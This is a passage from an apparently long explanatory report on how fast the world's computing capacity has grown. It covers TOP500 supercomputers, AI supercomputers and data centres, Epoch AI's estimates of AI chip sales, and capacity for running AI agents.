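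More recent figures cover only China. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports that the industry ministry put the country's AI computing at 2,592 exaFLOP/s at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. This is a doubling time of about nine months. The increase implies about 1,050 exaFLOP/s in September 2025, and the National Data Administration's figure for three months later is 50% higher. The two agencies may define AI computing differently, so the ministry's own year-on-year comparison is safer than a series that combines their figures.

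### Adding phones, PCs and consoles

Consumer devices probably had far more capacity than servers until very recently. AI Impacts' central estimate for GPUs and TPUs in early 2023 is more than four times CAICT's total for all servers and supercomputers at the end of 2022. Both figures mainly measure 32-bit arithmetic, so most of the difference must come from devices that CAICT leaves out, unless one of the estimates is badly wrong.

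A reader's comment on AI Impacts' 2016 estimate seems to contradict this. The reader multiplied four billion personal computers and phones by 3 billion FLOP/s each, and estimated that they had a total of only 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s in 2021. But the reader's own examples were a laptop with 2.5 trillion FLOP/s and a games console with 6 trillion, so the speed per device is a thousand times too low. At 3 trillion each, the total would be 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s, or about 20 times CAICT's world total for that year. This is probably too high, since many phones are slower than laptops, but the total would exceed CAICT's even if the average device were ten times slower.

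The rapid growth of AI servers therefore had a smaller effect on the world total than on CAICT's series. AI servers made up about half of CAICT's total in 2022, or roughly 450 exaFLOP/s. Subtracting that from AI Impacts' estimate of 3,980 exaFLOP/s leaves about 3,500 exaFLOP/s for GPUs in other devices. If the capacity of these GPUs grew 25% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the total including CAICT's machines would have risen from about 4,400 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2022 to 10,600 in June 2025, or 42% a year. The growth rate would be 61% with AI Impacts' low estimate and 35% with its high estimate.

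All three rates are below the 81% a year that Hilbert and López's wider total averaged between 1986 and 2007. For the central estimate to match that rate, the capacity of GPUs in consumer devices would have had to grow by about 79% a year. By Coyle and Hampton's figures, the cost per operation of GPUs fell by about 17% a year after 2015, so people would have had to spend nearly 50% more each year on the GPUs in their phones, PCs and consoles.

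## Supercomputers and AI clusters

The computing power of the largest computers is better documented than the world total. The TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers twice a year since 1993 by their speed on one test. The combined speed of its 500 machines doubled about every 13 months until 2008, but only about every 23 months between 2020 and 2026.

AI companies have built very large machines that mostly don't appear on the list. The performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled about every nine months from 2019 to early 2025. The record capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

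### How the TOP500 measures speed

Each machine on the list runs LINPACK, a program that solves a large set of linear equations. Solving *n* equations takes roughly ⅔*n*³ operations, and dividing this number by the running time gives a speed in 64-bit FLOP/s. The rules bar algorithms that would raise the score by using fewer operations.

The list's editors explain in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) that they wanted measured speeds because people published outlandish estimates for machines that didn't work reliably or didn't exist. They chose LINPACK partly because it had by far the most published results in the early 1990s. Its main rival had enough results to rank only 40% of the machines.

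### The slowdown after 2008

Until 2008, the speeds of the first and last machines on the TOP500 list and the average speed all grew about 1.91× a year, doubling every 13 months. Growth slowed first at the bottom of the list, where the speed of the 500th machine rose only 1.55× a year after 2008, doubling every 19 months. Strohmaier and colleagues found a similar slowdown from 2013 in the average, and therefore in the combined speed of all 500 machines. A few very large machines at the top of the list probably delayed the slowdown in the combined speed.

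The slower pace continued into the 2020s. The table's 2020 figures come from TOP500 (2020), those for 2024 and 2025 from the blog post *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*, and the latest sum from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

| List | Sum of all 500 machines, exaFLOP/s | 500th machine, petaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 2.22 | 1.23 |
| November 2020 | 2.43 | 1.32 |
| June 2024 | 8.21 | 2.13 |
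| November 2025 | 14.99 | 2.57 |
| June 2026 | 18.74 | – |

The sum grew 43% a year between June 2020 and June 2026. TOP500 (2026) reports that the top ten did not change between June and November 2026 and that only 27 machines were new, so the sum was probably only a little higher in November.

The speed of the 500th machine has doubled only about every five years since 2020, so the list's combined speed increasingly depends on the machines at the top. In June 2026, a single Chinese supercomputer, LineShine, entered the list in first place with 2.2 exaFLOP/s, and the combined speed rose by 3.75 exaFLOP/s from the previous list.

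Strohmaier and colleagues traced the slowdown to the number of processors in each machine. They looked at new systems without GPUs or other special processors and split their growth into two factors:

growth in performance = growth in processors per machine × growth in performance per processor

Performance per processor rose 1.45× a year throughout, as chipmakers added cores. The number of processors per machine rose 1.29× a year until 2008 and 1.07× a year afterwards. Multiplying these rates gives yearly growth in performance per machine of 1.87× before 2008 and 1.55× after it, close to the list's growth rates.

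The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* gives the end of Dennard scaling as the cause instead. These explanations are compatible if machines became harder to enlarge once smaller transistors no longer limited power use. The Next Platform also suggests that some buyers delayed spending while they waited for the first exascale machines, which reach one exaFLOP/s.

Owners also began to replace their machines less often. Until about 2012, about 190 of the 500 systems were new on each list, enough to replace the list in about 16 months. At 27 new systems per list, that would take more than nine years. The Next Platform (2015) had already reported record-low growth over the previous two years. It noted that few systems were being replaced and that the next big government machines were not due until late 2016 to 2018.

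### Machines missing from the list

Growth in the computing power of TOP500 supercomputers slowed in the same years that growth in training compute sped up. Private machines missing from the list explain some of this contrast, but not how it began.

The TOP500 is voluntary, and Pilz and colleagues point out that cloud companies have little reason to take part. Running LINPACK takes up machines and engineers that could be earning money, and publishing the result would show competitors what a company owns. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid attention and US sanctions. Even with LineShine in first place, China had only 18 systems on the November 2026 list, compared with 163 for the United States, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Some American owners also stay away, including the National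 Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois (The Next Platform, 2025).

A single machine missing from the TOP500 can now be large compared with the whole list. Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips by March 2025. The Chip Letter gives a speed of 26 trillion 64-bit FLOP/s for the slower H100 model. At that speed, the chips' combined peak would be about 5 exaFLOP/s, a third of the TOP500 sum in November 2025. Colossus's LINPACK score would be lower, but still high enough for first place by a wide margin.

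In the early 2010s, though, AI training was too small for the AI machines missing from the list to matter. Training AlexNet in 2012 took about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. At its LINPACK speed, the fastest supercomputer on the 2015 list could have performed that many in about 15 seconds. Researchers could therefore increase training compute thousands of times without building a machine larger than existing ones.

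Counting ordinary company data centres wouldn't restore the old growth rate either. By the rough estimates in the previous section, the capacity of the world's data-centre servers grew about 36% a year between 2010 and 2018, more slowly than the performance of the 500th machine on the list.

Machines missing from the list have become much more important since about 2020. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the low number of new systems to AI data centres taking up the new hardware. If that is right, the list is slowing partly because the chips are going into machines that owners don't submit.

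Measuring speed in 64-bit arithmetic, as LINPACK does, also understates the growth in AI capacity. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle, which has GPUs, with Japan's Fugaku, which has none. Eagle is only about 1.3 times as fast as Fugaku on LINPACK, but almost seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

### AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025

Pilz and colleagues built a dataset that doesn't depend on owners submitting results. They searched the web for announcements and news reports, then added systems from the TOP500 and from Epoch AI's records of notable AI models. They counted a system as an AI supercomputer if it contained AI chips on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. The dataset includes about 500 systems for January 2019 to February 2025.

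Performance here means the chips' rated peak speeds added together, usually in 16-bit arithmetic. The growth rates come from lines fitted to the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating, except that the last two rows separate the leading systems by owner:

| Leading AI supercomputers | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 18 months |
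| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 18 months |
| Power requirement | 2.0× | 12 months |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | 13 months |
| Performance, company-owned systems | 2.7× | 8 months |
| Performance, government and university systems | 1.9× | 13 months |

Growth came equally from more chips and faster chips. Performance per chip rose faster in these systems than the 1.38× a year for AI chips in general, probably because the systems' owners bought the newest and fastest chips.

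Dividing performance growth by cost growth implies that performance per dollar rose about 1.3× a year. Higher spending therefore contributed much more to the growth of these machines than cheaper computing did.

The nine-month doubling time describes the top ten machines as a group, and the performance of the largest machine grew more slowly. In January 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 chips. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had about seven times as many chips and over 50 times the performance. The leader's performance therefore doubled about every 13 months, or every 11 months if Colossus is rated at its 8-bit speed. Summit was exceptionally large for its time, and several other machines from 2017 and 2018 lie well above the later trend line. Part of the rapid growth after 2019 may therefore be companies catching up with government laboratories.

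Pilz and colleagues also compare their 2.5× a year with an estimate that the fastest machine on the TOP500 improved by 1.45× a year from 1994 to 2023. That estimate looks too low for the whole period. The top machine's speed rose from 59.7 billion FLOP/s in 1993 to 33.9 quadrillion in 2015, or about 1.8× a year, and then by about 1.46× a year from 2015 to LineShine in 2026. AI supercomputers did grow faster than traditional ones, but the difference from the growth rate of the 1990s is much smaller than the comparison suggests.

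Most owners don't publish power or cost figures, so Pilz and colleagues usually had to estimate them. For power, they started with the rated power of the chips and multiplied it by 2.03 for the rest of the computing equipment, then by a factor for cooling and electrical losses. For Colossus, this gives:

200,000 chips × 700 watts × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 313 megawatts

The chips account for less than half of this. The cost estimates include servers and networking as well as chips, minus a 15% bulk discount, and come to about 70% more than the price of the chips alone. The estimate for Colossus is about $7 billion. The researchers expect 90% of their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true figure.

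Companies owned less than 40% of the computing performance in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. Their true share was probably higher in both years, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do.

The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes an estimated 43% of Meta's capacity and 20% of Microsoft's, but none of Apple's and less than 4% of Google's TPUs, so its total is a poor guide to the world total. The trend for leading systems is more reliable if the dataset includes most of the largest machines, but Pilz and colleagues found a matching machine for only about half of the 25 largest training runs.

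Training compute has grown faster than the largest machines, and longer training runs can account for the difference. The performance of the largest company-owned systems, rated at their fastest number format, grew about 3.0× a year, and the longest training runs became 1.4 times as long each year. Together these allow training compute to grow about 4.2× a year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for frontier models after 2018.

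### AI data centres since 2024

Epoch AI has since followed the largest AI data centres site by site. These sites held the record at different times:

| Date | Site | Capacity, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft, Atlanta | 370,000 |
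| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 |

A line fitted to the records gives growth of 3.3× a year, or a doubling every seven months. The records are few and uncertain, so Epoch AI repeated the fit 1,000 times with random errors added to the capacities and dates. Most results were between 2.3× and 5.1× a year, or doubling times of ten to five months. The 2.5× that Pilz and colleagues found for 2019–2025 is within this range, so growth among leading machines as a group may not have sped up. The record itself, however, seems to have grown faster than it did between Summit and Colossus.

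Few companies disclose how many chips a site contains, so Epoch AI usually works from its electricity supply:

capacity = power available to the chips and their servers ÷ power needed per H100-equivalent

Satellite images show when buildings and equipment appear. Nearly all the electricity computers use turns into heat, so the visible cooling equipment can indicate how much power a building can handle. Permits and company statements can give the power supply directly. Epoch AI then assumes the site uses the chips its owner buys most, such as TPUs at Google.

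An H100 and its share of the server need about 1.4 kilowatts, based on the factors that Pilz and colleagues used for Colossus, so a site with 100 megawatts for computing could run about 70,000 H100s. With chips that perform twice as many operations per watt, the same site would have about 140,000 H100-equivalents. A wrong guess about the chips can therefore cause a large error even if the power figure is right. Estimates are more reliable for a few sites, including Colossus 1 and 2, where the owner disclosed the type and number of chips. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the actual capacity and within three months of the actual date.

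The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3× a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity grew 3.3× a year, so capacity per watt improved by roughly 40% a year. Epoch AI calculates most of the capacities from power and the efficiency of the chips it assumes each site uses, so the 40% isn't an independent measurement of chip efficiency.

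At the end of March 2026, the dataset included 5.2 million operating H100-equivalents, about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity. By 16 September it covered an estimated 44%, across 86 sites. Even if the world total had stayed the same, this wider coverage would have raised the capacity in the dataset by about 70%. Adding up the sites at each date therefore can't give the growth rate of the world total.

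### Why the largest machine and the total grow at different rates

Suppose ten companies each own a cluster of 10,000 identical chips, 100,000 in all. The next year they add another 100,000. If they divide these equally, every cluster doubles, and so does the total. If one company adds 55,000 and the others add 5,000 each, the total still doubles, but the largest cluster grows 6.5-fold. If the leading company then puts its next purchase at a new site, the total can double again while the largest cluster stays the same size.

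AI companies concentrated their chips in 2025. The largest site grew almost fivefold, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 470,000 a year later, while the total sold worldwide tripled. The largest site held about 2% of that total. Because this share is so small, the largest site could grow faster than the total for many years before reaching any limit.

The record may now stop growing for a while. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and expected no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. It described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre in November. World capacity could still grow in the meantime, because companies can keep adding chips at other sites. Epoch AI expects the record to return to its earlier trend in late 2027 or early 2028, when two much larger sites are due.

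### Rated speed and delivered speed

All the figures for AI supercomputers and data centres are sums of the rated speeds of separate chips. Linked chips deliver less than this because they have to exchange results and wait for one another. Suppose one chip needs ten seconds for a step of a calculation. Ten chips can divide the arithmetic and finish it in one second, but if they then spend a quarter of a second exchanging results, the step takes 1.25 seconds, and the cluster is only eight times as fast as one chip. With 100 chips and the same exchange time, the step takes 0.35 seconds, and the cluster is only about 29 times as fast.

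A better network shortens the exchange. Pilz and colleagues note that owners can upgrade a slow one for about 10–20% of the whole system's cost. They therefore kept systems in their dataset even when the network might have been too slow for efficient training.

LINPACK results show how much of its rated speed a machine can deliver under favourable conditions. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s, about 80% of its theoretical peak of 2.736. In an earlier edition of the TOP500 list, R&D World counted 311 of the 500 systems that achieved at least 60% of their peak, including 199 that exceeded 70%.

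Other work can run far more slowly than LINPACK, which does so much arithmetic on each number it takes from memory that slow memory hardly affects the score. On HPCG, which depends much more on memory, LineShine reaches only 0.022 exaFLOP/s, about 1% of its LINPACK speed. It reaches 7.92 exaFLOP/s on a third test, which allows some of the arithmetic to use fewer bits (TOP500, 2026). Its measured speed therefore varies 360-fold with the task and the number format.

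For AI training, Pilz and colleagues assume that chips achieve 40% of their rated speed on average. Software affects this share. They cite an assessment that AMD's MI300X was less useful for large-scale training than the H100, despite its higher rated speed. A single job may also be unable to use a data centre's full capacity, because the owner may divide the chips among several clusters or use many of them to serve customers.

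Scientific applications run slower than the LINPACK benchmark on supercomputers, but the gap has been fairly steady, so it has barely affected measured growth. Strohmaier and colleagues compared the top machine's LINPACK speed with the speed of each year's Gordon Bell Prize winner, an award for scientific applications on large computers. From 1993 to 2014, LINPACK speed grew 1.89× a year and the winners' speed 1.85×. The winning applications ran at about half the LINPACK speed on average, and this ratio fell only slightly. No comparable series exists for AI clusters, which have grown faster and depend more on low-precision arithmetic.

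## The stock of AI chips, 2019–2026

Even the largest AI data centre holds only a small part of the world's AI chips, so measuring the total means counting the chips manufacturers sell. Epoch AI does this mainly by dividing each company's revenue by the average price of its chips. It estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

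Most of the growth since 2023 came from higher spending. In 2025, though, better chips contributed about as much as spending did.

### From revenue to numbers of chips

Nvidia chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, but the company rarely discloses how many it sells. It does report its revenue from data-centre computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say when they present the results, and divides each part by an estimated price:

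number of chips = revenue from computing hardware × the model's share ÷ average price per chip

In the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from its new Blackwell generation of chips. Epoch AI puts the price of the main model, the B200, between $33,000 and $42,000, with a middle value of about $37,000:

$11 billion ÷ $37,000 per chip ≈ 297,000 chips

The two ends of the price range give 333,000 and 262,000 chips. Epoch AI then converts Nvidia's financial quarters into calendar quarters by assuming that sales are constant within each quarter. About 71% of this financial quarter fell in 2024, or about 212,000 chips. The published estimate for the last three months of 2024 is slightly lower, at 201,000, partly because Epoch AI subtracts 1% to 5% of revenue for software and cloud services.

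Prices are the weakest part of this calculation. Nvidia publishes no list price for its recent AI chips, and reports of the H100's price range from $20,000 to $40,000. Some reports give the price of the chip alone, while others give the chip's share of the price of a complete server, which is higher.

An error of the same percentage in every year's price would change the estimated number of chips but not its growth rate. Epoch AI assumes that the average price of an H100 or H200 fell from about $31,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. If the price stayed the same, Epoch AI has overstated the annual growth in sales of these chips by about 10%, which is small compared with growth of 2.5×.

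### Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said how many chips of the two latest generations the company had shipped through October, leaving out China:

| Generation | Nvidia's statement | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 3 million | 2.54 million |

Huang actually spoke of six million Blackwell chips, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.

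The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks. Huang also said the four million chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, whereas Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's revenue gives Hopper about $126 billion. Epoch AI then raised its assumed prices for 2024 and 2025, partly to fit Huang's count. For Blackwell, the estimate is about 15% too low, possibly because Epoch AI set the price slightly too high or Nvidia sold more of the cheaper versions than Epoch AI assumed.

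### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

To add up chips of different speeds, Epoch AI compares each one with the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit speed)

Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because AI companies now widely use it to train and run models. The A100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100, has a peak speed of 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with about 1,979 trillion for the H100. One A100 therefore counts as 0.32 H100-equivalents, and the 226,000 A100s Nvidia sold in the second quarter of 2022 count as about 71,000.

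The conversion matters most when several generations are on sale together. Epoch AI gives these estimates for Nvidia in the last quarter of 2024:

| Chip | Number sold | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 681,000 | 1 | 681,000 |
| H20 | 325,000 | 0.15 | 49,000 |
| B200 | 201,000 | 2.53 | 508,000 |
| All three | 1,208,000 | – | 1,238,000 |

Nvidia designed the H20, a much slower version of the H100, to sell in China under US export rules. It made up 27% of the chips but only 4% of the capacity. The B200 made up 17% of the chips and 41% of the capacity.

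Counting chips can miss rapid growth in computing power. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold about 3% fewer AI chips than a year earlier, but the chips it sold had 2.9 times as much combined computing power.

Converted to H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimates for the two generations total about 10.7 million, and the figures from Nvidia's Huang total about 11.6 million. The 8% difference is less than a month's growth at the pace of 2025.

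### Google, Amazon and the other makers

Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs, so they have no market price. It designs them with the chipmaker Broadcom, which has them made and sells them to Google. Epoch AI therefore starts with Broadcom's revenue. In its 2024 financial year, Broadcom had $12.2 billion in revenue from AI products, 65–70% of it from custom processors. Subtracting the $987 million that Meta reported spending with Broadcom leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google.

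For the price of a TPU, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then allows for Broadcom's profit margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

A chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500 at a 60% margin. Epoch AI considers margins from 50% to 65% plausible, which would put the price between $2,000 and about $2,860. The margin alone can therefore change the estimated number of TPUs by about 40%.

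Amazon's chips were the hardest for Epoch AI to count. In January 2026, Epoch AI used evidence about data centres to estimate that Amazon had installed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon put the number at just over 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that figure. Each Trainium2 is worth about two-thirds of an H100, so the first estimate was too high by roughly 740,000 H100-equivalents. The error was large relative to Amazon's total but only about 5% of the world total at the time.

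AMD reports a single revenue figure for all its data-centre products, including ordinary processors. Epoch AI estimates how much of this revenue came from AI chips, using AMD's statement that they brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and again divides by price to get the number of chips.

Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates for the Chinese company Huawei, which vary widely. For 2025, they range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. The low figure comes from the US government and may cover only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI uses the high figure, which equals about 530,000 H100-equivalents. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese maker, said in its annual report that it sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for other devices, which leaves 110,000 AI chips, or about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

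Together the two Chinese companies supplied about 4% of the capacity sold in 2025, so even a large error in their figures would hardly change the total. The count leaves out chips from several other makers, including Intel and Cerebras, and those that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. Epoch AI thinks the omitted chips probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. It considers most of its estimates uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and is most confident in those for Nvidia.

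### Growth since 2019

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for AI chips. They differ in what they count and in the years they cover:

| Quantity | Period | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity of Nvidia chips | 2019–2024 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| Capacity sold each quarter | 2022–2025 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Capacity sold each quarter | 2023 | about 6× | less than 5 months |
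| Capacity sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Total capacity sold | 2025 | about 3× | 7 to 8 months |

The first rate covers Nvidia alone, but it is the only one that starts before 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the combined speed of Nvidia's AI chips rose from about 26 exaFLOP/s in the first quarter of 2019 to about 3,900 exaFLOP/s in the last quarter of 2024. By then, the Hopper generation, released two years earlier, made up 77% of the total.

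Growth in this series was fairly steady until 2023, when it slowed to 1.9× even though Nvidia's sales surged that year. The series may overstate the capacity added before the surge. It shows chips of the A100's generation adding about 530 exaFLOP/s during 2022, while the newer sales data imply only about 230, assuming that both use 16-bit speeds. The series may include less powerful chips of that generation that the newer data leave out. If the newer data are right, the stock was smaller when the H100 arrived and has grown faster since then than the series shows.

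Epoch AI describes the 3.3× rate as growth in total available capacity, but fitted it to the amount all the makers sold each quarter. The 90% interval is 2.7× to 4.1×, or a doubling time of six to eight months.

The data include AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, which may overstate growth slightly. Between the second quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, quarterly sales grew about 3.4× a year with these companies included, and about 3.2× a year for Nvidia and Google alone.

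The surge in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2.5× rate since then comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026).

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s had been sold. At full load, these chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, excluding servers and cooling, or about twice New York City's average consumption.

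Epoch AI raised the figure to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in May. At least part of the five million increase came from chips sold before January, because the January total included Nvidia's sales only up to October 2025, while the May figure covers all of that year.

The total for late 2026 is probably about twice as large, at around 40 million H100-equivalents. Companies had bought about 16 million by the end of September 2025. If the 2.6× growth that Epoch AI reported in November 2026 covers roughly the following year, the total reached about 42 million. A second estimate starts from sales of about four million in the last quarter of 2025. If sales grew at 2.5× a year, the total reached about 39 million by the end of September 2026. Both calculations use Epoch AI's sales data, so their agreement is only a check on the arithmetic.

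### A slowdown or a gap between generations

Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in quarterly sales has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also be a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

The arrival of Blackwell sped up growth. The combined capacity sold by Nvidia and Google grew 2.6× in the year to the third quarter of 2024, when the H100 and H200 were still Nvidia's main chips. It grew 3.1× in the following year, as Blackwell took over, even though spending on AI chips grew much more slowly than before.

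To estimate the likely size of these swings, suppose spending on chips grows 70% a year. If a dollar buys only 6% more computing than the year before, as in the period before Blackwell, the capacity sold grows 1.8×. If a dollar buys twice as much as the year before, the capacity sold grows 3.4×. One year of each averages about 2.5× a year, the same as the trend since 2024. Growth could therefore fall well below 2.5× for several quarters without any lasting slowdown.

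Google's supply of AI chips has also grown unevenly. According to Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, the capacity of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models. Capacity was 2.5 times the 800,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had estimated for the third quarter of 2025, so over the full year Google's supply grew no faster than the industry's trend.

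Weak demand is an unlikely reason for slower growth. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the early months of 2026. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, also found that demand for AI models' output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A lull between chip generations seems more likely than a lasting slowdown, but it will take several quarters of Rubin sales to tell.

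### How much came from spending

Growth in the capacity sold combines growth in spending with growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI has estimated both for each quarter from 2023 to 2025, after adjusting for inflation. Adding up the quarters gives these yearly figures:

| Year | Spending on AI chips, billion 2025 dollars | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in capacity sold |
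|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 120 | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
| 2025 | 196 | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× |

Spending on AI chips tripled in 2024, while performance per dollar rose only slightly. In 2025 performance per dollar grew more than spending. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, spending rose 16-fold and performance per dollar 2.5-fold, so the capacity sold each quarter rose about 40-fold, or a little over five doublings. Spending accounted for about four of those doublings.

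The capacity column shows faster growth in 2025 than the 2.7× that Epoch AI gives in H100-equivalents, probably mainly because of the B300, which became Nvidia's best-selling chip late that year. In H100-equivalents, the B300 counts the same as the B200. In the spending data, it counts as about one and a half times as much computing as the B200, because this measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits and so includes the B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic. Measured at 8 bits, performance per dollar rose about 1.7× in 2025, about as much as spending.

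Over the whole period, performance per dollar grew about 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell.

These figures describe the average dollar spent, so they also depend on which companies' chips people buy. Google's TPU v6e, for example, delivers almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100. The two chips have nearly the same 8-bit speed, but the TPU's price is lower because Epoch AI counts what Google pays Broadcom, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's high profit margin. In 2025 the TPU v6e accounted for less than 5% of spending but about 13% of the capacity. If companies buy more TPUs, average performance per dollar can rise even if the chips don't improve.

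The pace looks similar over a longer period. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, the version of the B300 sold with an ordinary Nvidia processor, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as much computing. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold in nine years, which is also about 49% a year. Comparing two chips is a rough method, and Epoch AI elsewhere gives a historical rate of about 30% a year. Neither rate is evidence that a sudden improvement in chips caused the surge of 2023.

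The present growth depends on rising spending, which limits how long it can last. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. If investment kept growing 70% a year, it would pass 8% of today's world output after four more years. If it stopped growing, the capacity sold each year would grow only as fast as performance per dollar, at 30% to 49% a year. That capacity would double every 21 to 32 months, close to the pace of Moore's law.

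### Capacity for running AI agents

All of these figures measure capacity by peak arithmetic speed, which can be a poor guide to capacity for running finished AI models (inference). Jason Li's index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) measures the world's capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. It grew 4.6× in a year, a doubling time of about five and a half months. Peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6× in the same year, a doubling time of just under nine months.

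The difference arises because Epoch AI's index takes into account memory and the links between chips. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each about as long as a short word. For every new token, the chip has to read the model's internal numbers from memory, which can take much longer than the arithmetic.

Suppose a model consists of 100 billion numbers of one byte each. A chip reads four trillion bytes a second from memory and performs 2,000 trillion operations a second. Reading the model once takes 25 milliseconds. Each token needs about two operations per number, or 200 billion in all, which take 0.1 milliseconds. With a single user, the chip would spend almost all its time waiting for memory.

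The chip can work more efficiently by serving many users together. If it produces one token for each of 100 users at the same time, it still reads the model only once, and the arithmetic takes 10 milliseconds. But it also has to read a separate record of each user's text so far, and agents build up long records as they work. If each record is one billion bytes, reading all 100 takes another 25 milliseconds.

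Memory then takes 50 milliseconds per step and arithmetic only 10. If the chip can do both at once, the step takes 50 milliseconds. Doubling the chip's memory speed would double the amount of text it produces, but doubling its arithmetic speed would not increase it.

Memory also matters, because it limits how many records a chip can hold. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because its peak 8-bit speed is the same as the H100's, but it has 76% more memory, so it can serve more agents at once.

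Many models are too large for a single chip, so companies divide them among several. Slow links between those chips delay every token. Nvidia now sells most Blackwell chips in racks that connect 72 of them with fast links. The spread of these racks, and of chips with more memory, probably explains much of the difference between the two growth rates.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, likewise note that inference performance can improve much more than raw computing speed. But the 4.6× covers a single year, in which newer chips were replacing older ones, and applies to one kind of work. A job limited by arithmetic would have gained much less from the same hardware. No one has calculated a similar index for earlier decades, so we can't tell from the 4.6× whether capacity is growing faster than it did before 2010.

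## Why the measurements differ, and what they show together

Measured doubling times for computing power range from about five months to almost four years. Most of this spread comes from differences in what researchers counted, and when:

| Quantity | Period | Unit | Coverage | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1952–2010 | FLOP | 19 milestone AI systems | 21 months |
| Training compute | 2010–2025 | FLOP | 428 notable AI models | 5.4 months |
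| Training compute | since 2020 | FLOP | Largest language models | 5.2 months |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2006 | Transistors | Microprocessors | 22 months |
| Speed of one machine | 1975–2009 | Calculations per second | Personal computers | 18 months |
| Throughput of one machine | 2015–2023 | SPEC score, whole numbers | Mostly servers | 46 months |
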